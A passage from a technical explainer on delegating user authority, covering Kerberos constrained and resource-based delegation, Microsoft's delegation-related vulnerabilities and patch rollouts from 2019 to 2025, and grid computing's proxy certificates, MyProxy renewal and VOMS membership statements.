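| Proxy ticket | Nadia's workstation, when it requests a ticket for the database | The database, the only service that can decrypt the ticket | Nadia's name and the PROXY flag |
| Forwarded TGT | A domain administrator decides who may receive TGTs, but nobody limits where they work | Nadia's workstation, if it respects OK-AS-DELEGATE | Nadia's name and the FORWARDED flag |
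| Constrained delegation | A domain administrator, on the application server's account | The KDC | Nadia's name and a list of intermediaries |
| Resource-based constrained delegation | The database's administrator, on the database's account | The database's KDC | Nadia's name and a list of intermediaries |

### A chain of three hops

A service that has obtained a user's authority through S4U2proxy can use that authority to make another request. Suppose the database stores old sales figures on an archive server and has to act for Nadia there. Her authority then passes through the web server, the application server and the database, which makes three hops. With constrained delegation, the web server's account lists the application server, the application server's lists the database, and the database's lists the archive server.

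Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation* works through a chain of the same length. Applied to the portal, it produces four tickets.

| Who requests the ticket | Service it is for | User named in it | Intermediaries listed in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's workstation | Web server | Nadia | None |
| Web server | Application server | Nadia | Web server |
| Application server | Database | Nadia | Web server, application server |
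| Database | Archive server | Nadia | Web server, application server, database |

Each service sends the KDC its own TGT and the ticket it has just received. The received ticket must be forwardable. The KDC checks the requesting service's list, copies Nadia's name and authorization data into the new ticket, and adds the requesting service to the intermediaries.

The KDC checks one hop at a time, so nobody has to approve the whole chain. If a domain administrator adds the archive server to the database's list for another application, the database can then use the archive on behalf of portal users too. Resource-based delegation has the same limitation. When the database requests a ticket, the KDC checks whether the archive server's list includes the database, but not whether it includes the web server or the application server.

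This chain also breaks the rule that rights may only shrink. The web server can't get a ticket to the database in Nadia's name, but the application server can, because which services each one can get tickets to depends on its own list, not the previous service's. The lists also don't limit what a service may do once it has a ticket, because they name services, not files or operations. If Nadia may delete sales records, the application server may delete them in her name, even if she only asked for a chart.

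The intermediaries appear in a part of the PAC called S4U_DELEGATION_INFO. Microsoft defines three fields for it: the name of the target service, the number of intermediaries and their names. The KDC creates the structure at the first S4U2proxy request, then copies and extends it at each later one. Because the KDC signs the PAC, the application server can't remove the web server's name from the list before it asks for the next ticket.

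A forwarded TGT leaves much less information. If the web server has Nadia's forwardable TGT, it can pass a copy to the application server, which can use it to query the database. The FORWARDED flag on the resulting ticket shows that someone forwarded Nadia's credentials, but not who.

The sources disagree about how to describe the S4U2proxy ticket. FreeIPA says it shows both the user and the service acting for her, which would make it delegation in the strict sense. Microsoft says the receiving service treats the request as coming from the user, which is impersonation. Which description fits depends on whether the receiving service reads the list of intermediaries. A database that reads the list can detect that the ticket didn't come directly from Nadia. One that checks only her name and groups will treat the application server exactly as it treats her, without the separate "B for A" entry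 that Abadi and colleagues wanted on the access list.

Microsoft says the structure is mainly for auditing. The Windows log entry for a ticket request includes the user, the requested service, the client's address and the intermediaries. An auditor can see that the application server obtained a database ticket in Nadia's name after a request that came through the web server. The entry doesn't record which figures the application server then read, or whether Nadia had asked for them, so the auditor would have to check the portal and database logs.

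KDCs that don't use Windows PACs need another way to protect the list. MIT Kerberos 1.8 adopted a method from Heimdal, another Kerberos implementation. The KDC computes a keyed checksum over the user's name, login time and authorization data, and the services her authority has passed through. It verifies the checksum before extending the chain. K5Wiki notes that application servers don't need to interpret this part of the ticket, so a database can accept the request without identifying the intermediaries.

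## What went wrong with Kerberos delegation, and what was changed?

The safety of Kerberos delegation depends on the settings, flags and signatures that limit it. Between 2019 and 2025, Microsoft corrected five faults in these protections. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### Forwarded tickets between organisations

A server that receives forwarded TGTs puts every user who connects to it at risk. Inside one company, the administrators who accept this risk are at least responsible for both the server and the users, but that is no longer true when two organisations connect their networks.

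Active Directory groups domains into forests, and a company often has its own forest. A trust between two forests lets users from one log in to services in the other. Suppose Nadia's company buys a delivery firm and sets up a trust so that its staff can use the firm's order system, which the firm's administrators have marked as trusted for delegation. When Nadia opens the order system, her workstation forwards a TGT to it. An intruder who controls the firm's forest can use that TGT to reach her mail or the payroll system at her own company.

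So the delivery firm has made a security decision about another company's accounts. Microsoft acknowledges in *Updates to TGT delegation across incoming trusts in Windows Server* that this "violates the security boundary between forests". Constrained delegation avoids this problem because the service never receives the user's TGT.

Windows Server 2012 had already added a setting that let the users' side block forwarding over a particular trust. But the setting allowed forwarding by default, which Microsoft later called unsafe. MITRE's catalogue entry *CVE-2019-0683* (2019) attributes the vulnerability to "a default setting".

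Microsoft changed the default in stages. In March 2019 it added the switch to Windows Server 2008 and 2008 R2. The May update blocked forwarding on new trusts between forests and on new external trusts, which link individual domains in different forests. The July update extended the block to existing trusts, unless administrators had chosen to keep forwarding.

After the July update, users could still log in to a service across a trust, but the service could no longer act for them elsewhere. Microsoft advised administrators to switch such services to constrained delegation, but this doesn't always work. If the order system needs a file from the store at Nadia's own company, her authority has to pass to the delivery firm's forest and back, and constrained delegation does not support such round trips.

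A company that needs the round trip can allow forwarding again. Many external trusts have a protection called quarantine, which Microsoft says administrators must turn off first. Microsoft also recommends Credential Guard, a Windows security feature, on users' computers. But Credential Guard stops a computer from forwarding any TGTs, so the order system still couldn't act for anyone whose computer runs it.

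The switch is also easy to set incorrectly. In one note in its guidance, Microsoft reverses the values and warns that services will fail if an administrator sets the switch to Yes, the value that allows forwarding.

The 2019 change covers only trusts, so within a forest, a server marked as trusted for delegation can still collect TGTs from the company's own users.

### A flag that the service could change

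In constrained delegation, leaving the forwardable flag off a ticket protects users whose accounts are set to disallow delegation and limits services that lack permission to vouch for users. Both protections depend on the flag being unchanged when the service sends the ticket back.

That assumption was wrong, because the KDC's signature covered the PAC but not the flag. Microsoft's *Kerberos KDC Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2020), the advisory for CVE-2020-17049, states that a compromised service could tamper with a ticket that was not valid for delegation and make the KDC accept it. An intruder on the web server could have acted as the finance director at any service on the web server's list, even if the director's account had the no-delegation setting.

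Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 6.6 out of 10. An attacker needed high privileges to exploit it, and Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published the advisory.

To fix this, the KDC now also signs the service ticket. The service can't produce a valid signature for an altered ticket because it doesn't have the KDC's signing key. But the KDC couldn't reject unsigned tickets immediately, because tickets already in use had no signature and a company usually has several domain controllers (the servers that run the KDC), which don't all receive an update at the same time.

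Microsoft therefore divided the rollout into three phases.

1. From 8 December 2020, updated KDCs signed new tickets but still accepted unsigned ones. Administrators who wanted full protection had to update every domain controller, wait at least a week for old S4U2self tickets to expire, and then turn on enforcement themselves.
2. The update of 13 April 2021 removed the option to turn signatures off.
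3. The update of 13 July 2021 made KDCs reject unsigned tickets, and administrators could no longer override this.

During the first two phases, a company that installed the updates and did nothing else was still vulnerable.

### The jobs that the first patch broke

The December update was Microsoft's second attempt. The first patch, on 10 November 2020, stopped KDCs from issuing renewable tickets by default and from renewing existing ones. Microsoft pointed out that Windows clients never renew tickets, but many programs on other systems do, especially those that run unattended for days.

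A week later, Luke Hebert of Cloudera, which sells software for processing data on large clusters, reported failures at customer sites to MIT's Kerberos mailing list. He wrote that the change "obviously breaks long running processes". The programs could request new tickets instead of renewing old ones, but many projects would have to change substantially. Harwood (2020), an engineer at Red Hat, replied that Microsoft had not released details of the flaw. Developers outside Microsoft therefore had to work around the patch without knowing exactly what it protected against.

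Cloudera's support thread *Hue Kerberos Ticket Renewer Issue* describes one affected site, where tickets lasted one hour and were renewable for up to seven days. Both programs that renewed the tickets had stopped, and restarting them didn't help. An overnight job that Nadia left running there would have needed a renewal within the first hour.

Administrators had no setting for the new signatures that was safe for every kind of unattended job. With signatures off, scheduled tasks, clusters and business applications that used S4U could fail for all clients, according to Microsoft's notice, which the Windows news site AskWoody reproduced. Delegation across several domains could fail with signatures on if any domain controller along the way lacked the update.

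Microsoft (2020) released an emergency repair for Windows Server 2016 on 19 November, one of several that week, and replaced the whole patch in December. It said the December version fixed all known issues, but according to its deployment guide, service tickets did not become renewable again under the default setting until April 2021.

### A flag that the KDC didn't check

Signing the flag achieves little if the KDC then ignores it. With resource-based delegation, the KDC sometimes did. Microsoft corrected this separately as CVE-2020-16996.

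The vulnerability was in the written rule, so a programmer who followed it perfectly would have reproduced the flaw. The errata to Microsoft's *[MS-SFU]: Kerberos Protocol Extensions Service for User and Constrained Delegation Protocol* show the old text, which required the KDC to reject a non-forwardable ticket only if the user's account also had the no-delegation setting. In September 2021 Microsoft deleted the condition about the account setting, so the KDC must now reject every non-forwardable ticket.

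Microsoft warned in particular about companies that combine resource-based delegation with Protected Users, an Active Directory group for sensitive accounts. Presumably a member of the group could have a non-forwardable ticket without having the separate account setting, and the old check let such tickets through.

The December 2020 update added the stricter check but left it off. The March 2021 update turned it on, though administrators could still disable it. The check also broke some setups that companies had created deliberately. Suppose the web server may act for Nadia at the application server only if she logged in with Kerberos, but uses resource-based delegation to reach an archive for users who logged in with a password. With the check on, the Kerberos-only restriction also applies to the archive, so the web server can no longer reach it for those users.

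### A new signature on the PAC

In November 2022 Microsoft also had to strengthen the protection of the PAC. Microsoft's *KB5020805* explains that an attacker could alter PAC signatures and gain higher privileges (CVE-2022-37967). Constrained delegation and its audit trail both depend on the PAC, although *KB5020805* doesn't describe the vulnerability as a delegation flaw.

The KDC first added a new signature without checking it. From December 2022 it checked the signature and logged any problem but still let the user in, so administrators could find outdated domain controllers before enforcement began. Even so, Microsoft postponed one of the later phases from April to June 2023.

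| Change | First available | On by default | Can administrators opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on forwarding TGTs across trusts | 2012, or March 2019 on older versions | May 2019 for new trusts, July 2019 for existing ones | Yes |
| Rejection of unsigned service tickets | December 2020 | July 2021 | No |
| Rejection of non-forwardable tickets in resource-based delegation | December 2020 | March 2021 | Yes |
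| Rejection of tickets without the new PAC signature | November 2022 | July 2023 | Not since October 2023 |

The November 2022 updates caused login failures that could affect any use of Kerberos in a company, according to *Microsoft fixes Windows Kerberos auth issues in emergency updates* (2022), a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT. Microsoft said its security changes should not have had this effect. The updates also changed other parts of Windows login, so the new PAC signature may not have caused the failures.

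Delegation broke again in April 2025, after updates that included Microsoft's protections against another Kerberos vulnerability. heise online's *Windows Server 2025* reported problems with some certificate-based logins and with certificate-based S4U delegation. Smart card and single sign-on products were among those at risk.

### A missing check on who the user is

The KDC relies on the service to name the user in an S4U2self request, so nobody else must be able to change the name in transit. Microsoft had already amended the S4U specification in December 2022 to forbid the KDC from converting this name to a standard form.

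CVE-2025-60704, which Microsoft patched on 11 November 2025, is a more serious problem with the same kind of request. *Windows Kerberos Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), from the public vulnerability database GCVE, describes it only as a "missing cryptographic step" that lets an attacker gain privileges over a network. Silverfort, the security company that found the flaw, links it to delegation. Its *You win some, you CheckSum* identifies two weaknesses, one in how Windows cryptographically ties the user's identity to an S4U request and the other in how the client checks the KDC's replies in some older modes that are still available.

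The attacker has to get between two machines on the network and, according to Microsoft's advisory as reproduced by GCVE, wait for a user to start a connection. A successful attacker could gain administrator privileges. Silverfort reports that its researchers could impersonate any user and eventually take over the whole domain. In Nadia's company, an attacker might turn a request made on her behalf into one made on behalf of a domain administrator.

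Microsoft rated the severity 7.5 out of 10, assuming that the attacker starts with no privileges, but Silverfort says the attacker first needs stolen credentials for the company's network. Silverfort sells products that protect logins, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Microsoft knew of no attacks when it released the patch.

The patch covers Windows versions from Server 2008 to Server 2025. Silverfort advises companies that can't install it yet to monitor all their constrained delegation, which could be a lot of work if they use delegation for many services.

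### Does one rule explain these failures?

One possible generalisation is that a limit fails when the party it restrains can alter it, or when nobody checks it. Microsoft fixed one flaw of each kind in December 2020. In CVE-2020-17049 the service could alter the flag that restrained it, and in CVE-2020-16996 the KDC didn't always act on the flag, even though it was intact. Either fix would have been incomplete without the other. The PAC flaw also fits, as far as Microsoft describes it, because an attacker could alter the data that determined their own privileges.

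CVE-2025-60704 fits the rule only in part. A check was missing, but the attacker was an outsider on the network, not the service that the KDC's limits restrain. The weakness also concerned the user's identity, which is not a limit. To cover this case, the rule would have to include any data the KDC uses to make its decision and anyone who could gain by changing that data.

The rule doesn't fit forwarded TGTs within one forest. A forwarded TGT doesn't limit which services its holder can reach, so there was no limit to alter or check to skip. The rule fits better across a trust. The delivery firm's administrators decided whether their own server could receive TGTs from Nadia's company, so the firm controlled a restriction that was needed to restrain it.

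A limit can also be intact, checked and still too generous, as when a service's list includes targets that it doesn't need.

Three of the five cases are at least partly design faults. Kerberos did not restrict where forwarded TGTs could be sent, the KDC's signature did not cover the forwardable flag, and the specification for resource-based delegation contained the wrong rule. Microsoft's public description of the PAC flaw is too brief to show whether it was a design fault or a coding fault. CVE-2025-60704 looks mainly like a coding fault. Black Hat Europe's *You Win Some, You CheckSum* (2025), the summary of Silverfort's conference talk, calls it a "logical vulnerability" in Microsoft's implementation. However, the older modes that Silverfort mentions suggest that the design contributed.

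Misconfiguration is harder to separate from the rest. The security company Checkmarx classifies the forest-trust problem under *Incorrect Default Permissions*, but the administrators who left the setting unchanged had accepted Microsoft's default. "Misconfiguration" better describes an administrator who marks a server as trusted for delegation unnecessarily, or who adds payroll to the delegation list of a service that only draws charts.

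The kind of fault affects how hard it is to repair. Microsoft could release the 2025 patch for all affected versions on one day. The new signatures took eight to eleven months to become mandatory, even though Kerberos has the advantage that only the KDCs had to be updated to check them. For the forest-trust problem, Microsoft could change the default but had to let companies restore the old behaviour, because some of their applications had no replacement for it.

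## How did grid computing let unattended jobs act for a user?

Forwarded Kerberos tickets became most dangerous when two organisations connected their networks, and grid computing involved dozens or even hundreds of organisations from the start. A grid joins computers, storage and instruments at different institutions so that researchers can use them together. In *The Anatomy of the Grid*, Foster, Kesselman and Tuecke call a group of people and institutions that share resources under agreed rules a "virtual organisation". One of their examples is the thousands of physicists who work on a detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and pool their institutes' computers to analyse its data. Each institute still decides who may use its own machines.

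### Jobs that don't exist yet

In *A Security Architecture for Computational Grids*, the first detailed security design for grids, Foster, Kesselman and colleagues describe a physicist who starts a program to analyze a new data set at the site that holds the data. The program turns out to need a simulation for comparison, so it contacts a broker at a second site to find idle computers. The broker starts the simulation on computers at two more sites, which read parameters from a file system at a fifth. The physicist has a different account name at each site, and the sites use different login methods. A computation like this can run for days or weeks, so the physicist can't stay at the keyboard to log in each time.

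A grid job chooses its sites as it runs, so nobody can set up the necessary permissions in advance. In *X.509 Proxy Certificates for Dynamic Delegation*, Welch, Foster and colleagues therefore wanted users to be able to delegate at short notice without an administrator, and to delegate to a job that has no identity of its own because it doesn't exist until the user submits it. An ordinary certificate would take too long to get, since a certificate authority first has to check who is applying. The rights should go to the job rather than the computer that runs it, because other people's jobs may be running on the same machine.

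Nadia's report agent is in a similar position when it brings in the chart agent at midnight.

### Why the builders didn't use Kerberos

*A National-Scale Authentication Infrastructure* (Butler, Welch and colleagues, 2000) describes two US research consortia with about 50 member institutions. An early effort to persuade a core group of members to run Kerberos, in the hope that it would spread to the rest, failed for "technical, financial, and political reasons". A site that adopted Kerberos for logins from other sites also had to use it internally, which many couldn't afford. The sites would also have had to negotiate a large number of agreements to accept each other's users, and many didn't want to give up that much control.

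Welch and colleagues object mainly that Kerberos requires agreements between whole organisations, even if only a few people at each one use the grid. With certificates in the standard X.509 format, the owner of a single machine can trust an outside certificate authority without the rest of the organisation having to trust it, and the authority doesn't have to trust anyone in return. Foster and Kesselman (2022), in *The History of the Grid*, also cite the agreements between institutions as the reason for choosing public-key technology. All these accounts come from people who built the alternative, but the failed attempt at the consortia suggests that the problem was real.

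Their alternative was the Grid Security Infrastructure (GSI), part of the widely used Globus Toolkit. By 2000 it ran at more than 80 sites. GSI handles logins between sites without changing each site's internal login system. Each site keeps a map file that links the name in a user's certificate to a local account, so a user without an entry gets no access. Sites that used Kerberos internally could run a modified KDC that accepted a grid credential and returned an ordinary Kerberos ticket.

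### The proxy certificate

In the 1998 design, a program on a machine near the user held a temporary credential and acted for the user while they were offline. A job that needed another computer had to send its request to this program. Foster and colleagues admitted that a single program would become a bottleneck, but they saw problems with letting jobs obtain resources themselves. The user would have to build a policy into every job, and an intruder at any site could make fraudulent requests in the user's name.

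GSI later let jobs do this anyway, with proxy certificates. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004) made the format an internet standard, RFC 3820, in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*. The standard draws on Kerberos tickets and Neuman's restricted proxies.

A proxy certificate looks like an ordinary X.509 certificate, but the user, not a certificate authority, signs it. Its holder can sign another one for the next program. The user could create a proxy certificate without contacting anyone, whereas Kerberos delegation requires contacting the key distribution center (KDC).

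Each proxy certificate's name is its issuer's name with one component added. If Nadia's certificate is named "Nadia", the report agent's proxy might be "Nadia/8241" and the chart agent's "Nadia/8241/5530". The added component should be unique, and Globus computes it from the new public key. A site that knows only Nadia can ignore the additions and look up her name in its map file. But a number like 5530 doesn't identify the chart firm. Tuecke and colleagues considered including a record of who had delegated to whom, but left it out because they couldn't agree on what it should contain. A relying party can therefore count the delegations but may not learn who made them.

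Each proxy certificate also has its own key pair. The private key is usually stored in an ordinary file, protected only by the computer's file permissions, so that a job can use it without anyone typing a passphrase. This makes it easier to steal than the user's long-term key. However, a thief can act only within the proxy's limits and until it expires, and the user doesn't need to replace the long-term certificate.

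The policy field specifies which of the issuer's rights the holder receives. It identifies a policy language and, if necessary, contains a policy written in that language. The standard doesn't provide a language for detailed restrictions, so the issuer and the relying party have to agree on one, as they did with Neuman's proxies. Every relying party must recognise two basic policies:

- **Inherit all** passes on all the issuer's rights. In the words of the standard, such a proxy "effectively impersonates" its issuer. GSI normally gives the application only the user's name, so the application can't distinguish the job from the user.
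- **Independent** passes on no rights. The certificate only gives its holder a unique name, to which other people can then grant rights.

An issuer can also limit how many further proxies may follow in the chain. A limit of zero prevents the holder from delegating, and without a limit the chain can grow indefinitely. Tuecke and colleagues suggest that a limit of zero could stop a thief from using a stolen proxy to start more jobs at services that start a job only if they receive a proxy for it. But the same limit would stop Nadia's report agent from delegating to the chart agent.

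The user could instead sign a separate statement of rights, called an attribute certificate, for each program. Tuecke and colleagues saw reasonable arguments for both methods. But attribute certificates require the user to know in advance which programs will take part, and they require more changes to existing software.

### Delegation over a network

Suppose the report agent already has a proxy from Nadia and wants to delegate to the chart agent. Welch and colleagues describe a five-step procedure for this.

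1. The two agents connect and authenticate each other. The report agent uses its proxy and the chart agent uses its own ordinary certificate. They set up a connection that reveals any tampering.
2. The report agent signals that it wants to delegate, and the chart agent generates a new key pair.
3. The chart agent puts the new public key in a certificate request and sends it to the report agent.
4. The report agent fills in the policy and other limits, then signs the new certificate with the private key of its own proxy.
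5. It sends the certificate back, and the chart agent stores it with the new private key.

Only the request and the finished certificate cross the network, and neither is secret, so the agents don't need to encrypt the connection. To forward a Kerberos ticket, by contrast, the workstation must also send a session key. The procedure also meets Crispo and Christianson's requirement that the recipient create its own key.

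On one European grid, a submitted job carries the proxy's private key, according to the user guide *Proxy Certificates*. Anyone who steals the key in transit or from the computer running the job can impersonate the user.

Generating a new key pair for every delegation also takes computing time. On a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, Welch and colleagues measured an average of 0.18 seconds for a 1,024-bit key and 1.35 seconds for a 2,048-bit key. A server that receives many delegations could slow down badly, and an attacker could overload it by sending many requests. Shorter keys are faster to generate, and Globus 3.0 used them because proxies expire soon. But an eavesdropper can record a file transfer and attack the key after the proxy has expired, when the data may still be sensitive. The sample proxy in the user guide has a key of only 512 bits.

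### Checking the chain

When the chart agent presents its proxy to a file store, the store needs to check every certificate back to Nadia's.

1. It validates Nadia's ordinary certificate, which must lead back to a certificate authority that the store trusts.
2. It checks the signature on the first proxy with Nadia's public key, then the signature on the second with the key in the first. Both proxies must still be valid.
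3. It checks that each proxy gives the previous certificate's name as its issuer and adds exactly one component to that name.
4. It checks that the chain is no longer than any of the proxies allows.
5. It collects the policies from all the proxies for use in deciding what the chart agent may do.

As with Neuman's bearer proxies, the chart agent must also prove that it has the private key for the last certificate.

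A valid chain doesn't yet give the chart agent permission to do anything. The store often checks the chain when the connection opens, before the agent has requested a file. It must therefore either be able to apply the chain's policies later or reject any proxy that contains them. If it can't interpret one of the policies, it must refuse the request or decide as if the chain had not been presented.

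The rights that remain at the end of a chain are the user's own rights, reduced by every policy along the way. Let R₀ be the set of things the store allows Nadia to do, and let Pᵢ be the set of things that the policy in proxy number i allows. If nobody grants the proxies any extra rights, the holder of proxy number n has the rights

Rₙ = R₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

The symbol ∩ (intersection) keeps only what appears in both sets. For an "inherit all" proxy, Pᵢ contains everything, so it removes nothing. For an "independent" proxy, Pᵢ is empty, so the holder inherits nothing. An intersection can't be larger than any of the sets in it. The inherited rights therefore can't grow at any hop, which constrained delegation in Kerberos doesn't guarantee.

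A proxy has its own name, so a third party can grant it rights directly. If Gᵢ stands for those extra rights, the full rule is

Rᵢ = Gᵢ ∪ (Rᵢ₋₁ ∩ Pᵢ),

where ∪ combines two sets. Tuecke and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer called Steve, who may use files A and B. He issues a proxy whose policy allows files A and C, and an authority that the file server trusts grants the same proxy the right to read file D. For reading, the result is

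{D} ∪ ({A, B} ∩ {A, C}) = {A, D}.

The proxy can't read B because Steve's policy leaves it out, and it can't read C because Steve has no right to C. Its right to read D comes from a source other than Steve, so a proxy can have rights that its user lacks, and the rule R₁ ⊆ R₀ holds only for inherited rights. Adding rights from elsewhere is useful when a job has to combine permissions from several sources, which is the "composable" aspect on the list that Bucci and colleagues adopted.

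The guarantee depends on the relying party applying the policies and on each issuer not creating two proxies with the same name and key but different policies. If an issuer did, someone could substitute one proxy for the other and change the rights of every proxy further down the chain. The standard doesn't prevent issuers from doing this, so the relying party has to trust them not to.

### Steve's file transfer

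In the standard's main example, Steve wants to move large files between machines on his company's grid. His private key is on a smart card, and the transfer service he uses may wait until after working hours, when he is offline. Without restrictions, the transfer works as follows.

1. Steve enters the card's PIN once, and a program on his laptop creates an "inherit all" proxy. He can then remove the card.
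2. The program submits the transfer request and delegates a second proxy to the transfer service.
3. That night, the service uses its proxy to log in to the source and destination machines with Steve's rights. It delegates a further proxy to each machine.
4. The two machines connect directly. Each knows the unique name of the other's proxy, so it can confirm that it has reached the right machine before they copy the file.

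The storage machines don't need any information about the transfer service, because they treat its requests as Steve's. But an intruder on the transfer service would have all of Steve's rights until the proxy expired. The intruder could read and change his other files or start jobs in his name.

Steve can prevent most of this with a policy. Suppose he only wants to copy file F1 on machine H1 to file F2 on machine H2. He gives the proxy the policy

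P₁ = {read F1 on H1, write F2 on H2}.

H1 then checks that the policy allows reading F1, and H2 checks that it allows writing F2. The proxies that the service delegates to the two machines inherit the same limits. An intruder could still copy F1 or write false data to F2, but couldn't read or change Steve's other files or start any jobs. The policy can't ensure that the data written to F2 really comes from F1, so Steve still has to trust the service with the transfer.

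Welch and colleagues rarely used such restrictions in practice, because each application needed its own support for them.

### MyProxy and jobs that run overnight

The standard defines no mechanism for revoking a proxy certificate, so grids relied on short lifetimes. The default was eight hours in Welch and colleagues' software and 12 hours in the European user guide, which also mentions a general limit of 24 hours. *Proxy lifetime limits* (2007), a notice from the EGEE Operational Security Coordination Team to the sites of a European grid project, explains that short-lived credentials help security teams quickly control a malicious user's access.

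Short lifetimes don't suit unattended work. If Nadia creates an eight-hour proxy at 6 p.m. on Thursday, it expires at 2 a.m., ten hours before her report is due. A grid job might still be waiting in a queue then. She could choose a longer lifetime, but a job's duration is hard to predict, and anyone who stole the proxy could also use it for longer.

Grids solved this with MyProxy, an online store for credentials that its developers had built for a different problem. Researchers wanted to use grids through websites called portals, but web browsers can't delegate proxies. Novotny, Tuecke and Welch explain in *An Online Credential Repository for the Grid* that portals had typically kept copies of their users' long-term credentials, and each copy increased the risk of theft. With MyProxy, the user stores a proxy on a server, by default for one week, and chooses a user name and passphrase. The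 user later types these into the portal, which passes them to the MyProxy server and receives a new proxy that normally lasts a few hours.

For long jobs, the grid's job manager takes the place of the portal. Kouril and Basney (2005) developed this renewal service for a European grid. *USG Proxy Renewal with MyProxy*, a guide from EGI, the organisation that coordinates Europe's grids, gives default lifetimes. With those defaults, Nadia's night would go roughly like this.

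1. Before leaving, she stores a one-week proxy in MyProxy. At 6 p.m. she submits the job with a 12-hour proxy.
2. At 5:30 a.m., half an hour before that proxy expires, the job manager requests a new one from MyProxy and passes it to the job.
3. The new proxy also lasts 12 hours, so the job can run past noon. If it needed more time, the job manager could keep renewing until the stored proxy expired.

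This is close to the "highly available agent" that Lampson and colleagues had proposed. It also partly substitutes for revocation. NCSA's *MyProxy SC05* (2005), slides from the US supercomputing centre that developed MyProxy, recommends turning off renewals when a job ends or someone suspects a break-in. But the job keeps its current proxy, so an intruder could use it for almost 12 more hours. In Lampson and colleagues' design, the whole chain lost its authority within about half an hour.

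A server that stores many people's credentials is also an attractive target. Novotny and colleagues want administrators to protect it as carefully as a KDC. Their server encrypts each stored proxy with the user's passphrase, so an intruder who copies the files can't use them immediately. Overnight renewal can't rely on this encryption because nobody is there to type the passphrase. EGI therefore has users store the proxy without a passphrase, and the MyProxy server issues renewals only to job managers it trusts. An intruder on the server could presumably use these proxies immediately.

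GSI's builders had avoided Kerberos partly because they didn't want to depend on central servers run by other organisations. MyProxy brought back a central server for long jobs, but any site or project could run its own.

MyProxy also helped people who found certificates hard to manage. Foster and Kesselman call this difficulty a major obstacle to the adoption of grids. A later version of MyProxy could keep the user's long-term key on the server and issue proxies from it, so the user only had to remember a passphrase.

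### VOMS and membership of a collaboration

A proxy certificate shows that a job acts for a particular physicist, but the site still has to decide what that physicist may do. Early on, each site's map file had to list every user, so when someone joined a collaboration, administrators at many sites had to add the new name.

The Virtual Organization Membership Service (VOMS) moves the membership list to a server run by the collaboration. According to the user guide, the physicist's software gets a proxy that includes membership information.

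1. The software creates an ordinary proxy and uses it to authenticate to the VOMS server.
2. The server returns an attribute certificate, signed for the collaboration, that lists the physicist's groups and any special role they have requested.
3. The software creates a new proxy that contains this statement and signs it with the physicist's long-term key.
4. The site where the job runs reads the statement and decides what those groups and roles may do there.

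The physicist signs the delegation, and the collaboration signs a statement of the physicist's membership. That statement might read "/cms/HeavyIons/Role=production", which means the physicist has the production role in the heavy-ion group of CMS, one of CERN's experiments. A site can give everyone with that role the same access without listing them by name.

Members always have the privileges of their groups, but they can wait to request a role until they need it. A physicist can therefore leave special privileges out of the proxy for a routine job. This is a rough form of attenuation, since a role reflects someone's position in the collaboration and doesn't by itself restrict a job to one file.

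The VOMS membership statement has its own expiry time, usually no more than 24 hours after it was issued. It normally expires together with the proxy, but the expiry times can differ, which often causes authorization problems according to the user guide. A job with a valid proxy can lose access because the membership statement inside the proxy has expired.

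## What went wrong with grid credentials, and why did grids move to tokens?

The proxy certificate standard let Steve limit a transfer service to two files, but most grid users' proxies carried all of the user's rights. Welch and colleagues, who had helped design the format, explained why in 2004.

### Why proxies carried full rights

Suppose Nadia gives the report agent a proxy with the policy "read the March spreadsheet". When the agent connects to the file store, a security library checks the certificates and passes the result to the store's main program. The main program then receives the agent's requests and opens the files.

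Neither the Globus library nor the main program can apply the policy alone. The library has the policy, but the agent hasn't requested a file yet, and a general-purpose library can't interpret rules about one application's files. The main program receives the file request, but the library normally gives it only the name "Nadia". If the library accepted the proxy and passed on that name, the program would let the agent open the payroll file as well as the March spreadsheet, because Nadia may read both. The library therefore has to reject a proxy that contains a policy unless there is some assurance that the program will enforce the policy.

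Welch and colleagues tried to supply that assurance by extending the interface between library and program so that a program could declare which policies it could handle. But each program needed this feature added separately, which proved difficult.

In practice, restricting a proxy made it less useful. A job with a restricted proxy would fail at any service that wasn't prepared for it, while an unrestricted proxy worked wherever the user had an account. Kerberos had the opposite problem. Many older programs ignore restrictions they don't recognise, so the job runs but the limit has no effect. To avoid both problems, the issuer and the relying party need to agree beforehand on what a restriction means, and the relying party's software has to enforce it.

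Welch and colleagues also considered "independent" proxies, which inherit no rights and get them from separate signed statements. Adoption of these proxies was slow too. TLS, which secured the connections, had no support for carrying such statements, so every application protocol would have had to change. Many services also couldn't enforce anything finer than group membership.

So full impersonation remained the norm. According to Bockelman's *The "Token Transition"*, services at US grid sites usually matched the certificate to a Unix account, and the client could do anything that account could do.

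### A chain without names

The standard also left out a record of who had received each delegation. Tuecke and colleagues write that a relying party might want this record if it learned that an intruder had taken over a grid service, so that it could disregard every chain that passed through that service.

Suppose the intruder is at the chart firm, and the file store receives a proxy named "Nadia/8241/5530". The chain shows when each hop happened, but not that the second led to the chart firm. The store can refuse all of Nadia's proxies or all proxies with two hops, but either would also block legitimate work. Otherwise, it must keep accepting chains that may include the intruder. Tuecke and colleagues suggest that a highly secure service might accept only one hop, or no proxies at all.

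They disagreed mainly about how much detail to record. One option was to name only the issuer and recipient at each hop. Another was to add the details of the delegated proxy and a signed statement from the recipient accepting it. Recording which machines took part would have been harder still, because network addresses are easy to fake and can appear different at each end of a connection. They postponed the decision to a later revision.

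In Kerberos constrained delegation, the KDC takes part in every hop, so it can add each intermediary to a signed list. Proxy certificates were attractive partly because they need no central server, but without one, the participants would have had to record the intermediaries themselves.

### Jobs that outlived their proxies

Grids relied on proxies having short lifetimes, so Welch and colleagues saw no pressing need to revoke them, and nobody had implemented a way to do it. In principle, a revocation list could identify each proxy by its issuer and serial number. A user could also have her long-term certificate revoked, but that would cancel everything she had delegated.

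Their argument holds only if proxies are short-lived, but many jobs needed more than a few hours. Mambelli, Coimbra and Box help develop GlideinWMS, which finds computers for physics experiments and sends the experiments' jobs to those computers. They report in *Transitioning GlideinWMS, a multi domain distributed workload manager, from GSI proxies* that some jobs waited in a supercomputer's queue for up to a few weeks and then ran for up to several days.

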